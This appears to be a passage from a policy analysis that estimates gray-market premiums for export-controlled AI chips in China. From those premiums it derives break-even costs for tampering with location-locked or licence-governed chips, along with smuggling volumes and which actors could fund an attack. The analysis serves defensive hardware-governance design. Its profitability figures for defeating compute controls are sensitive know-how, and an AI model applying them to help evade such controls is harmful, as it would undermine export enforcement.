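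The cost of financing depends on how long the money is tied up. A trader who borrows at 20% a year and waits three months for payment owes interest of 5% of the purchase price, or $1,875 on a $37,500 chip. Sometimes the buyer provides the money. In the Florida indictment, the Justice Department alleges that the group received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. A buyer who pays in advance bears the financing cost and part of the risk of loss, so the quoted price understates what the chip costs that buyer.

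Middlemen's fees are harder to estimate, partly because several middlemen may handle the same chip. If three each add 10%, a chip that costs $100,000 to deliver sells for $133,100. Some of the extra $33,100 pays for finding customers and checking goods, and some may be profit beyond what the middlemen would need to do the work.

How the premium changes with a chip's price also depends partly on whether middlemen charge a percentage or a fixed amount. Caulkins and Reuter regard the same question as open for drug markets. If the wholesale price of heroin rises by $25,000 per kilogram, the retail price may rise by about that amount or by the same percentage, which in their example would be ten times as much. Commissions, financing costs and seizure losses on smuggled chips mostly grow with the value of the chips, while freight and paperwork costs do not. So when a new model costs twice as much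 as its predecessor, the old ratio of gray-market to legal price is probably a better guide than the old dollar premium to the part of the new premium that covers costs. Neither predicts the part that is rent, which depends on scarcity.

The next table applies the same assumptions to the deal for 4,800 chips and to two reported prices for a B300 server in China, 7 million yuan in April 2026 and $3 million in early December. It assumes that freight costs $500 per chip, financing costs 5% of the purchase price, and smugglers lose one chip in ten. The B300 columns assume that the price includes value-added tax, and the 2024 column assumes that it does not.

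| Dollars per chip | 4,800 chips, 2024 | B300, April 2026 | B300, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or reference price | 37,500 | 68,750 | 68,750 |
| Markup or premium | 10,400 | 59,400 | 306,300 |
| Value-added tax | 0 | 14,700 | 43,100 |
| Freight and insurance | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Financing | 1,900 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Chips lost to seizure | 4,400 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Left for middlemen, legal risk and rent | 3,600 | 32,700 | 251,200 |

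In the 2024 deal, ordinary costs and losses make up two-thirds of the markup, and middlemen and legal risk could easily account for the rest. Under these assumptions, the seller would have lost money if the price included tax, so probably either the sale was untaxed or actual losses to seizure were below one in ten.

The December premium, by contrast, would leave about $187,000 for middlemen, legal risk and rent even if smugglers lost half their chips. Legal risk would explain that amount only if deals were small and prison sentences long. So if anyone actually paid the December price, most of this remainder must be rent. The April premium lies in between, and how it divides is the least certain, because changing the tax assumption alone would add $14,700 to the remainder.

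### Telling tight supply from loose supply

What can be inferred from a premium depends on whether supply is tight or loose. Supply is tight if a higher price would bring in few extra chips, and loose if it would bring in many. Delivery times are a useful sign: Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 took weeks rather than months to arrive, which suggests loose supply. The shortage of B300s in Shenzhen in December 2026 suggests tight supply. Sales volumes would be better evidence, but they usually become public long after prices do, if at all.

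| | Supply is tight | Supply is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **High premium** | Buyers want many more chips than arrive. Much of the premium is probably rent and could disappear if supply recovers. China in late 2026 fits this best. | Every chip is expensive to deliver, for instance because seizures are frequent. Most of the premium is cost and will probably last while enforcement stays the same. |
| **Low premium** | Few buyers without a chip would pay much more than the reference price, perhaps because they have good alternatives. This is the best evidence of weak demand. | Smugglers can deliver chips cheaply, so the controls are leaky. The keenest buyers may still value a chip at several times its price. China in 2024 fits this best. |

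## From the premium to a break-even tampering cost per chip

Smuggling a locked chip costs as much as smuggling an ordinary one. Someone selling an unlocked B300 in Shenzhen has to buy the chip, get it there and tamper with it, and the sale price has to cover all three. The break-even tampering cost, t*, is the most this seller could spend on tampering with each chip without losing money. It is normally lower than the premium and can be negative.

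### A chip that the attacker has to divert

Suppose an attacker buys 100 location-locked chips, which work only in permitted countries, at the reference price R. The attacker pays S per chip to divert them to a restricted market, where an ordinary chip sells for P, and then spends t per chip on tampering. A share y of the chips survives the tampering, and each of those sells for a fraction q of P.

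The sales bring in 100 × y × q × P, and the attacker has spent 100 × (R + S + t). The two amounts are equal when t is

t* = y·q·P − R − S.

P is the price of a chip that never had a lock. It is also what an unlocked chip is worth to an attacker who keeps it, because the attacker avoids buying an ordinary chip at P. R is the price of a locked chip where its sale is legal, and the examples below assume that the lock doesn't change that price.

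S covers freight, financing, chips lost to seizure, middlemen and compensation for legal risk. It should equal the cost of diversion, which in a tight market is much less than the price a smuggler can charge. The difference is the smuggler's rent, and a group that both smuggles and tampers can spend it on tampering. An attacker who buys locked chips from an independent smuggler may have to give up much of that rent, leaving less for tampering. A designer should assume that one group does both, since it has the larger budget.

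The survival rate y matters because when an attempt fails, the attacker loses the chip as well as the money spent on tampering. The formula treats ruined chips as worthless. If some could be sold for parts, t* would be slightly higher.

The factor q compares an unlocked chip with an untouched one in the same market, so it should include only what tampering makes worse. The owner may have to refuse updates that could restore the limits, the chip may run more slowly, and buyers may doubt that it will keep working. Including the loss of Nvidia's support in q would count it twice, because gray-market buyers already do without that support and P reflects this.

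Rearranging the formula shows how t* relates to the raw premium:

t* = (P − R) − (1 − y·q)·P − S.

The first term is the premium, the second is the value that tampering is expected to destroy, and the third is the cost of diversion. Since y and q cannot be more than 1 and S cannot be negative, t* equals the premium only if every chip survives, an unlocked chip is as good as an untouched one, and diversion is free.

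The value destroyed is a percentage of the full price P, so it can exceed a small premium. At a price ratio of 1.1, the premium is 9% of P. If nine in ten chips survive and sell at a 5% discount, tampering destroys 14.5% of P, so the attacker loses money even before paying for diversion or the tampering itself.

It should be clear what an estimate of tampering costs includes. t* is the cost per chip attempted. Dividing it by y gives the cost per working chip, so if half the chips fail, $50,000 per attempt means $100,000 per working chip. The formula covers only recurring spending on each chip, not the one-off cost of developing a method.

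### A governed chip already in the country

Suppose instead that the United States lets governed chips into a restricted market because of their limits. An owner there has already paid for the chip, legally, and that money is gone whether or not the owner tampers. What the owner puts at risk is the value of the chip with its limits working. If that value is L, the formula becomes

t* = y·q·P − L.

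L depends on the limit. A chip whose licence has lapsed does nothing, so L is close to zero and the owner could spend almost the full value of an unlocked chip. If the limit hardly affects the owner's work, L is close to P and tampering is not worthwhile. The table uses B300 prices of $125,000 in April 2026 and $375,000 in November, with y = 0.9 and q = 0.95.

| Value with limits working, as a share of P | t* in April 2026 | t* in November 2026 |
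|---|---|---|
| 0% (chip has stopped) | $107,000 | $321,000 |
| 30% | $69,000 | $208,000 |
| 60% | $32,000 | $96,000 |
| 100% (limits don't matter to the owner) | −$18,000 | −$54,000 |

These figures assume that an ordinary chip would still sell for as much once governed ones were legally available, which is doubtful.

A designer can influence L. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a fallback that slows the chip down instead of stopping it and that no regulator can revoke. They present this as a way to reassure owners about future rules, but it would also reduce the reward for tampering. In the April column, a fallback that preserved 30% of the chip's value would cut t* from $107,000 to $69,000. It would also weaken control, since everyone who breaks the rules would keep that 30% too. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could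 patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

For someone who does not yet own a governed chip and wants one only to unlock it, the local purchase price replaces L. If that price equals the US price, there is no diversion to pay for, and t* is closest to the raw premium.

Neither version of the formula applies to a chip that only reports its location, because that chip runs in China without tampering. The value of tampering with it is the reseller's expected loss from being caught, minus the value that tampering destroys. At the April price, tampering would destroy $18,000 per chip, so it would be worthwhile only if the expected loss from being caught exceeded that amount. Where an operator can remove the reporting software without putting the chip at risk, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, even a small expected loss would justify removing it.

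### Three dates for the B300

The next table applies the first version of the formula to a location-locked B300 that has to be smuggled into China. The prices come from the series in the section on reported prices. The November price is $375,000 per chip, based on the $3 million per server in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (2026).

The other three inputs are assumptions: y = 0.9, q = 0.95 and S = $15,000. No one has measured y or q, because there is no market in unlocked chips. S is the sum of the roughly $12,000 that freight, financing and seizures added to the cost of a B300 in the previous section and about $3,000 for middlemen and legal risk.

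| Dollars per chip | Late 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted-market price P | 70,000 | 125,000 | 375,000 |
| Reference price R | 62,500 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Raw premium | 7,500 | 56,000 | 306,000 |
| Expected sale proceeds, y·q·P | 59,900 | 106,900 | 320,600 |
| Purchase and diversion, R + S | 77,500 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| **Break-even tampering cost t\*** | **−17,700** | **22,900** | **236,600** |

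In late 2025 the attacker would have lost almost $18,000 per chip even if tampering had been free. The assumed S is probably too high for that date. Dealers were selling ordinary B300s in China at a premium of $7,500, so at least some of them must have been able to divert a chip for less than that, or to buy below the reference price. But even with free diversion the attacker would have lost money, because t* would still be about −$2,700.

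A negative result means that nobody would buy locked chips abroad to unlock and resell them. Locked chips may still need protection, because at the same late-2025 price, the owner of a governed chip that had already stopped working in China could have spent up to $60,000 on restoring it.

The April result is about 40% of the raw premium. Diversion accounts for $15,000 of the $33,000 difference, and the value destroyed by tampering accounts for the other $18,000. If the reported price included 13% value-added tax that the attacker had to pass on, P would fall to about $110,600 and t* to less than $11,000.

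By November, t* had reached 77% of the premium. The premium had grown to five and a half times its April level, but t* had grown to ten times, because the price rose while the assumed costs stayed the same. When t* is small, a modest change in price can double it or reduce it to zero.

The November figure also rests on the weakest evidence of the three, since nobody is known to have paid $3 million for a server. The September contract for 10.3 million yuan is better documented. It gives a price of about $192,000 per chip and a t* of $80,000, or $61,000 after removing the tax. It would be best to give both results for autumn 2026.

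### Which assumptions matter most

The table below varies the survival rate and the cost of diversion and keeps q at 0.95. Results are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Chips that survive | April, S = $5,000 | April, S = $15,000 | April, S = $30,000 | November, S = $5,000 | November, S = $15,000 | November, S = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 | 282,000 | 272,000 | 257,000 |
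| 90% | 33,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 | 247,000 | 237,000 | 222,000 |
| 70% | 9,000 | −1,000 | −16,000 | 175,000 | 165,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% | −15,000 | −25,000 | −40,000 | 104,000 | 94,000 | 79,000 |

The survival rate affects t* more than the diversion cost does at both dates. Going from the lowest survival rate in the table to the highest adds $59,000 to t* in April and $178,000 in November, while going across the range of diversion costs changes it by $25,000 at each date. Each extra dollar of diversion cost lowers t* by one dollar. One percentage point of survival adds about $1,200 at the April price and $3,600 at the November price, because each ruined chip is a lost sale.

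It is useful to calculate the survival rate at which t* falls to zero:

y = (R + S) / (q·P).

With S at $15,000, this is 71% in April and 24% in November. Even with no other tampering costs, an attacker in April would lose money by ruining three chips in ten. At the November quotes, the same attacker could ruin three in four and still make a small profit.

The assumption of 90% may also be too generous to the attacker, because B300s sell in servers of eight. It holds if the attacker can replace the ruined chips and assemble complete servers from the working ones. If not, and if failures are independent, only 0.9^8 = 43% of servers would have all eight chips working. Treating every incomplete server as worthless would lower the November result to $69,000 and make the April one negative. The true values are probably in between, since a server with seven working chips would still sell at some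 price.

Uncertainty about P is a separate problem. If B300 servers cost 5.5 million yuan in April, the low end of the reported range, t* was only about $2,000. For November, the $2.8 million that Downing reported gives a t* of $215,000, and Ferreira's maximum of $3.4 million gives $279,000. An April estimate could therefore be wrong about whether tampering is profitable at all, but it would clearly be profitable at the prices quoted in November, if anyone paid them.

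There is also a break-even price. With the same assumptions, tampering starts to pay when the Chinese price exceeds

(R + S) / (y·q) = $84,000 / 0.855 = $98,000 per chip,

or $786,000 per server. That is a price ratio of 1.4. Below it, an analyst need not spend much time on the cost of attacking diverted chips.

Chip designers also have more control over the survival rate than over any other variable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for a current licence and controls a simple operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

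The effect on y can be drastic. If disabling one block leaves the chip intact with probability r, and the attacker has to disable n of them, then

y = r^n.

For 5,000 blocks, r = 99.99% gives a survival rate of 61%, but r = 99.9% gives 0.7%. These values of r are invented. Nobody knows the real value, and a small change in it greatly changes the survival rate. The formula also assumes that blocks fail independently. A flaw shared by all the blocks, or a stolen licensing key, could unlock chips at almost no cost and without harming them. Petrie therefore recommends several different block designs in each chip and different keys for different batches.

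### Published cost targets

No published proposal appears to set a target in dollars per chip. Several describe how strong the protection should be, and two give figures that allow a rough comparison.

Petrie and Aarne argue for the principle closest to t*, that protection is good enough when getting around it costs most actors more than they gain. They say that whether a hardware attack can spread to many chips depends on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money needed per chip. The success rate is y, and the time and money per chip are part of t, but Petrie and Aarne estimate neither. They also review the best existing enclosures for shielding chips from physical interference, and conclude that a state could probably defeat them but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

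The same report mentions FIPS 140, a US government certification for cryptographic hardware. Four devices on sale had its highest rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. A regulation could easily require such a rating, but the rating measures physical defences, and an analyst cannot convert it into a sum of money to compare with t*.

Others set the standard by type of attacker. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends different defences depending on whether the chip's owner is barely adversarial, cheats in secret or openly defies the rules. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. He thinks governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering reliably, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible.

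In the formula, tamper evidence adds a cost to the attacker equal to the chance of discovery times the penalty. This expected penalty could be large for chips lawfully exported on condition that inspectors may visit, but it is much smaller for a chip smuggled into China, where an American inspector is unlikely to see it. CNAS likewise considers tamper evidence sufficient only where occasional inspections are possible. A location-locked chip meant to deter diversion therefore needs protection that disables it when someone tampers with it.

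The nearest thing to a cost target is Petrie's description of the attacker that the embedded off-switch should resist: a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project, trying to unlock chips on a large scale. The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Dividing one number by the other gives

$1 billion / 10,000 = $100,000 per chip.

This calculation, which Petrie does not make, gives an upper limit on what the project could spend per chip. If the budget also has to cover buying and diverting the chips, at $84,000 each, that takes $840 million and leaves $16,000 per chip for tampering, less than the April result. For 100,000 chips, the whole budget would be only $10,000 per chip.

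Assuming a fixed budget makes sense for an attacker who wants the chips for its own use. A commercial attacker can use sales of one batch to pay for the next, so its total spending can far exceed its starting budget. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $229 million at the April t* and $2.4 billion at the November t*. A mechanism that would exhaust the imagined project's $1 billion budget might therefore have been strong enough to deter a commercial attacker in April but too weak at the prices sellers were asking in November.

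Smart card chips, used in bank and identity cards, are an older example of the same reasoning. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) treats security as freedom from unacceptable risk rather than from all risk. By that standard, a chip counts as extremely secure if the only successful attack would cost hundreds of millions of euros. Like Petrie's $1 billion, this is a total, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips the attacker can use the attack on. A €300 million attack would cost €3,000 per chip if used on 100,000 AI chips, but €300,000 per chip if used on 1,000.

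Petrie's earlier firmware proposal prioritizes blocking attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, which is sensible for the same reason. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) set an even lower bar in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They consider a verification method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a determined buyer can get around it.

That weaker standard is reasonable for checks that work alongside others. In the formula, anything that adds to S reduces t* by the same amount, so better inspections can make up for a weaker lock. If enforcement had raised the cost of diversion from $15,000 to $40,000, t* would have been negative in April but still about $212,000 in November.

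### Setting a requirement

The result is best used as a cost that tampering must exceed, stated with its date and assumptions so that readers can update it when prices change. For example, at November 2026 asking prices, tampering with a location-locked B300 diverted to China should cost more than $237,000 per attempt if 90% of chips survive, unlocked chips sell for 5% less, and diversion costs $15,000.

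The required cost has to be calculated with the survival rate of the mechanism under review. Suppose that one design would cost an attacker $100,000 per attempt but leave 90% of chips working, while another would cost only $5,000 but ruin 80% of them. At November prices, the first falls short of its requirement of $237,000. For the second,

t* = 0.2 × 0.95 × $375,000 − $84,000 = −$12,750,

so even free attempts would lose money. The design that is cheaper to attack is the better deterrent. Comparing both with a single target would give the opposite ranking.

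One way to choose a margin is to replace the uncertain inputs with values that favour the attacker. The April requirement rises from $23,000 to $51,000 if every chip survives, unlocked chips sell at full price, and diversion costs only $5,000. With the same assumptions and the top quote of $3.4 million per server, the November requirement is $351,000. These targets are more cautious than the central estimates, but they are not the highest possible, because some buyers would pay more than the market price.

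Timing is harder to allow for. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take about three to four more years to lose their importance for frontier AI development. So a designer who starts in late 2026 is protecting a chip whose reference price and Chinese price are both unknown.

The price ratio makes it possible to carry an estimate over to such a chip. If diversion costs the same share of the reference price as in April, 22%, then

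t* = R × (y·q × price ratio − 1.22).

For a future chip that costs $100,000 where it is legal, t* would be about $33,000 at the April ratio of 1.8 and $343,000 at the November ratio of 5.4. At the late-2025 ratio of 1.1, the lock would seem to need no protection against commercial attackers, but that conclusion would have been badly wrong within a year.

It makes sense to lean towards the higher figure because chips stay in use for years, and a maker can correct some firmware after the sale but not a weak circuit. A brief price spike is less worrying if it would end before an attacker could develop a tampering method, buy chips and sell them. So the ratio to plan for is the highest one likely to last that long, which might be well below 5.4.

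Protection also costs money. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that users could bear a 1–2% increase in costs in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. On a $69,000 chip, 5% is about $3,450. With that budget, each dollar spent on protection would have to cost an attacker almost $70 to meet the November requirement. That is plausible for defences that ruin the chip when someone interferes with it, because the attacker then loses an expensive chip. It is much harder for defences that only add to the attacker's labour.

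Someone also has to measure what tampering costs. CNAS recommends red-team tests and a public prize for finding weaknesses in existing AI chips. If the Chip Security Act becomes law with its yearly assessments of tampering costs, the Commerce Department could recalculate t* at each assessment, using that month's prices, and check whether a mechanism that was strong enough a year earlier is still strong enough.

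## Whether the market is large enough to pay for developing an attack

The break-even tampering cost, t*, is the most an attacker can spend per chip without losing money. It excludes the one-time cost of developing the attack. A method that costs $100 million to develop adds $100,000 per chip if the attacker unlocks 1,000 chips, but only $1,000 per chip if the attacker unlocks 100,000. An attack that is expensive to develop may therefore be profitable only in a large market.

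### The break-even number of chips

Let F be the one-off cost of developing a method, including specialists, laboratory time and the chips they ruin while learning. Let v be the cost that recurs with every chip. For N chips, the cost per chip is

v + F/N,

and the attacker breaks even when this equals t*, which happens at

N = F / (t* − v).

Nobody has published an estimate of either cost for a governed AI chip, so F = $100 million and v = $2,000 are only illustrations. With the April 2026 value of t* for a location-locked B300, $23,000,

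N = $100,000,000 / ($23,000 − $2,000) = 4,762,

or about 4,800 chips in 600 servers. These are attempts. If 90% of chips survive, as the estimate of t* assumes, the attacker has about 4,300 working chips to sell.

The next table gives the break-even number for other development costs and for the two values of t* from autumn 2026.

| Development cost F | April 2026, t* = $23,000 | September 2026 contract, t* = $80,000 | November 2026 quotes, t* = $237,000 |
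|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 480 | 130 | 43 |
| $100 million | 4,800 | 1,300 | 430 |
| $1 billion | 48,000 | 13,000 | 4,300 |

At late-2025 prices t* was negative, so no number of chips would have been enough.

Designers can raise either F, the cost of developing the attack, or v, the cost of unlocking each chip. Doubling F to $200 million doubles the break-even number to about 9,500 chips, which a large smuggling operation might still reach. Raising v from $2,000 to $12,000 has nearly the same effect. But once v passes $23,000, the attacker loses money on every chip, so no market is large enough to pay for the attack. Raising F protects chips only if the market is smaller than the break-even number.

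Development can also fail. If the attack has a 50% chance of success and the attacker has to spend the whole $100 million before finding out whether it works, the break-even number is again about 9,500.

This assumes that one method works indefinitely. Suppose instead that Nvidia changes the security design with each generation of chips, and that an attacker can unlock 8,000 chips of the first generation, 3,000 of the second and 1,000 of the third. The attacker earns $21,000 per chip after repeated costs.

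| Generation | Chips | Earnings before development | Profit if the method carries over | Profit if F recurs in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 | $168m | $68m | $68m |
| Second | 3,000 | $63m | $63m | −$37m |
| Third | 1,000 | $21m | $21m | −$79m |
| Total | 12,000 | $252m | $152m | −$48m |

An attacker who had to develop each method from scratch would stop after the first generation of chips. In practice, some equipment and knowledge would carry over. If each later method cost $40 million, the attacker would break even at about 1,900 chips, so the second generation would be worth attacking but not the third.

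Redesigns also shorten the time an attacker has to use a method. If a generation sells for two years and the method takes one year to develop, the attacker has only the second year to find 4,800 chips. If Nvidia adds a fix to new chips halfway through a generation, the effect is similar.

### How many chips reach China

Smugglers don't publish their sales, so estimates of the whole trade extrapolate from known cases. The most detailed is Epoch AI's from April 2026, which measures the trade in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of sales inside China. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and records the spread of results.

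Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, identified in court cases and press investigations. Most of these come from the Supermicro prosecution (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000). Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that journalists or authorities detect about 25% of diversion.

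A rough version of the calculation takes the midpoint for the two large cases, which reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000:

191,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 = 611,000.

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 180,000 and 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could produce most of this spread. The study's main text puts the rate between 10% and 80%, and the rough calculation gives 1.5 million at 10% and 191,000 at 80%. A footnote puts the upper limit at 60%, which would raise the lower figure to 255,000.

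The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban in 2025, Epoch AI raises the upper limit to about 40,000 a year, because the Financial Times had found that the reseller Gate of the Era had almost $400 million in sales. Epoch AI then scales up the result because it assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

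Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on diversion, gives 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The combined interval is narrower partly because averaging random draws reduces their spread. The two estimates also share some evidence, including several deals that count as both diversion and resale, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

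An attacker has to unlock physical chips, and one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so N should be compared with Epoch AI's count of chips, not of H100-equivalents. That count is about 280,000 for 2025, with an interval of 110,000 to 751,000.

### Why the estimates differ

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions between chips and computing capacity and gives 90% intervals in parentheses.

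| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The chip counts are fairly close, but the gap in computing capacity is wider because the models assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assume about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does.

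The agreement on chip counts is weaker support than it appears because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI uses their ranges for the number of vendors and sales per vendor. Those two ranges produce most of Grunewald and Fist's estimate. Their geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips per vendor a year, or 118,000 chips a year in total. Grunewald and Fist also count chips obtained through cloud companies that smugglers set up abroad as fronts, but they give only a one-in-five chance that this route operated alongside the vendors.

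Grunewald and Fist estimated from news reports that an average vendor sold only about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips, about a tenth of the final estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on a small number of much larger sellers. They had good reason to include these sellers, since reporters found single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, but nobody knows how many such sellers there are.

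One new case can also change the results considerably. The Supermicro prosecution alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 to 107,000 chips, or about a fifth of Epoch AI's total for the two years. Some of the mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as servers shipped through Hong Kong. Still, such a large gap in trade with one country makes it hard to believe that only a few tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in total.

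Some evidence published since April suggests a smaller market, and some suggests a large one. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Excluding its chips would reduce the rough diversion estimate from 611,000 to about 435,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also repeats a claim that one alleged broker helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half of Epoch AI's total through 2025, but the claim comes from two anonymous people, and the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

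Documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million, and warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and that may be fair relative to its worldwide sales. But recovering the cost of a $100 million attack at the April price would take only 4,800 chips, which is less than 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and about 4% of its low estimate. Even if arrests cut the trade to a tenth of that median in 2026, 4,800 chips would be only 17% of the year's total.

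### The premium on a year's trade

Multiplying the volume for 2025 by the late-2025 premium gives the yearly sum at stake:

280,000 × $8,000 = $2.2 billion.

With Epoch AI's interval for the volume, the range is $0.9 billion to $6 billion. The premium is also uncertain because it is a small difference between two large, rounded server prices. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives these prices as "about 4 million yuan" and "around US$500,000". If the first was between 3.75 and 4.25 million yuan and the second was between $475,000 and $525,000, the premium was between $400 and $15,400 per chip.

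| Chips smuggled in 2025 | Premium of $400 | Premium of $8,000 | Premium of $15,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | $0.04 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 280,000 | $0.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 751,000 | $0.3 billion | $6.0 billion | $11.6 billion |

The values in the corners of the table are unlikely because they require both inputs to be extreme. The table also applies the B300's year-end premium to every chip, but Nvidia and its partners only began shipping that model in September, so most of the chips must have been other models. Using the B200's July premium of $15,000 to $24,000 instead would make the yearly total $4.2 billion to $6.7 billion. The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than a few billion dollars.

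Attackers could not have spent that money on tampering with diverted chips, because most or all of it already paid for smuggling. But at the limit of about $60,000 per chip, they could have recovered $100 million from about 1,700 governed chips that had stopped working inside China.

### Why 2025 volumes do not go with 2026 premiums

Multiplying the 280,000 chips by the November 2026 premium of $306,000 gives $86 billion. Using Ferreira's top quote gives $100 billion. By comparison, Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20 between its introduction in 2024 and the 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI.

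Combining the price during a shortage with the quantity from before it overstates the size of the market. Dealers could ask $3 million for a server because so few were available. If 280,000 more chips had arrived, the price would have been far lower.

In the earlier supply and demand example, buyers paid a total premium of $200 million both before and after arrests cut supply. They first bought 10,000 chips at a premium of $20,000 each, then 4,000 at a premium of $50,000 each. Multiplying the old volume by the new premium would give $500 million, which is more than the total premium in either period.

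Nobody has published a volume for 2026. At the November premium, about 7,300 chips a year would produce the same $2.2 billion as in 2025. Epoch AI called the outlook unclear and said only that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow. But Chinese demand grew in 2026, so the total could be higher or lower than in 2025.

### Who could pay for the method

To break even in the April example, an attacker has to buy and divert 4,800 chips at $84,000 each, for a total of about $400 million. It can use the proceeds from each batch to buy the next, so it does not need all that money at once. With batches of 500 chips, it needs $100 million for development and about $42 million for the first batch.

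Small sellers would struggle to raise the $100 million together. A seller that moved 200 chips a year would earn $4.2 million after repeated costs, so 24 such sellers would have to contribute a full year's earnings. They would also have to trust one another in a market where dealers routinely break contracts. Once the method worked, any member could pass it on to sellers who had not contributed. Competition would then push the price of unlocked chips down towards the repeated costs, and the group might never recover its investment.

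A specialist could solve part of this problem by developing the method alone and charging for each chip it unlocks. If it charged $12,000 per chip and had repeated costs of $2,000 per chip, it would break even after 10,000 chips. Small sellers would pay only for working chips, so together they could pay for an attack that none of them could afford alone. The specialist would still have to raise the development money and keep the method secret.

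Larger brokers are better placed to pay for developing an attack. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that journalists had interviewed members of eight separate H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network had provided evidence of completed transactions worth more than $100 million. At the gross margins of 22% and 51% in that year's reported deals, $100 million in sales would leave $22 million to $51 million before other expenses. A network with only one such deal would need outside money to pay for an attack.

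Gate of the Era was larger. Epoch AI's figures imply an average price of about $42,000 per chip, so its sales of $400 million in roughly three months correspond to about 9,600 chips, twice the break-even number. A broker of that size could recover the development cost quickly if it could find as many locked chips and sell them without driving down the price.

Large users can also keep the unlocked chips and need not share the method with anyone. They can afford to develop the attack, too. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news, includes a report that the AI company DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion. The $100 million attack would cost less than 1.5% of that to develop. As Grunewald and Fist note, DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on advanced chips.

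Demand may also be concentrating among fewer buyers. According to the same digest, large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying B300s without intermediaries in June 2026. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes Alibaba and Tencent as willing to pay almost any price for AI servers. That is probably an exaggeration, and a company willing to buy a banned server may not be willing to fund an attack on one. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions. Such a company might prefer to rent unlocked chips from a data centre, funding the attack through its rent.

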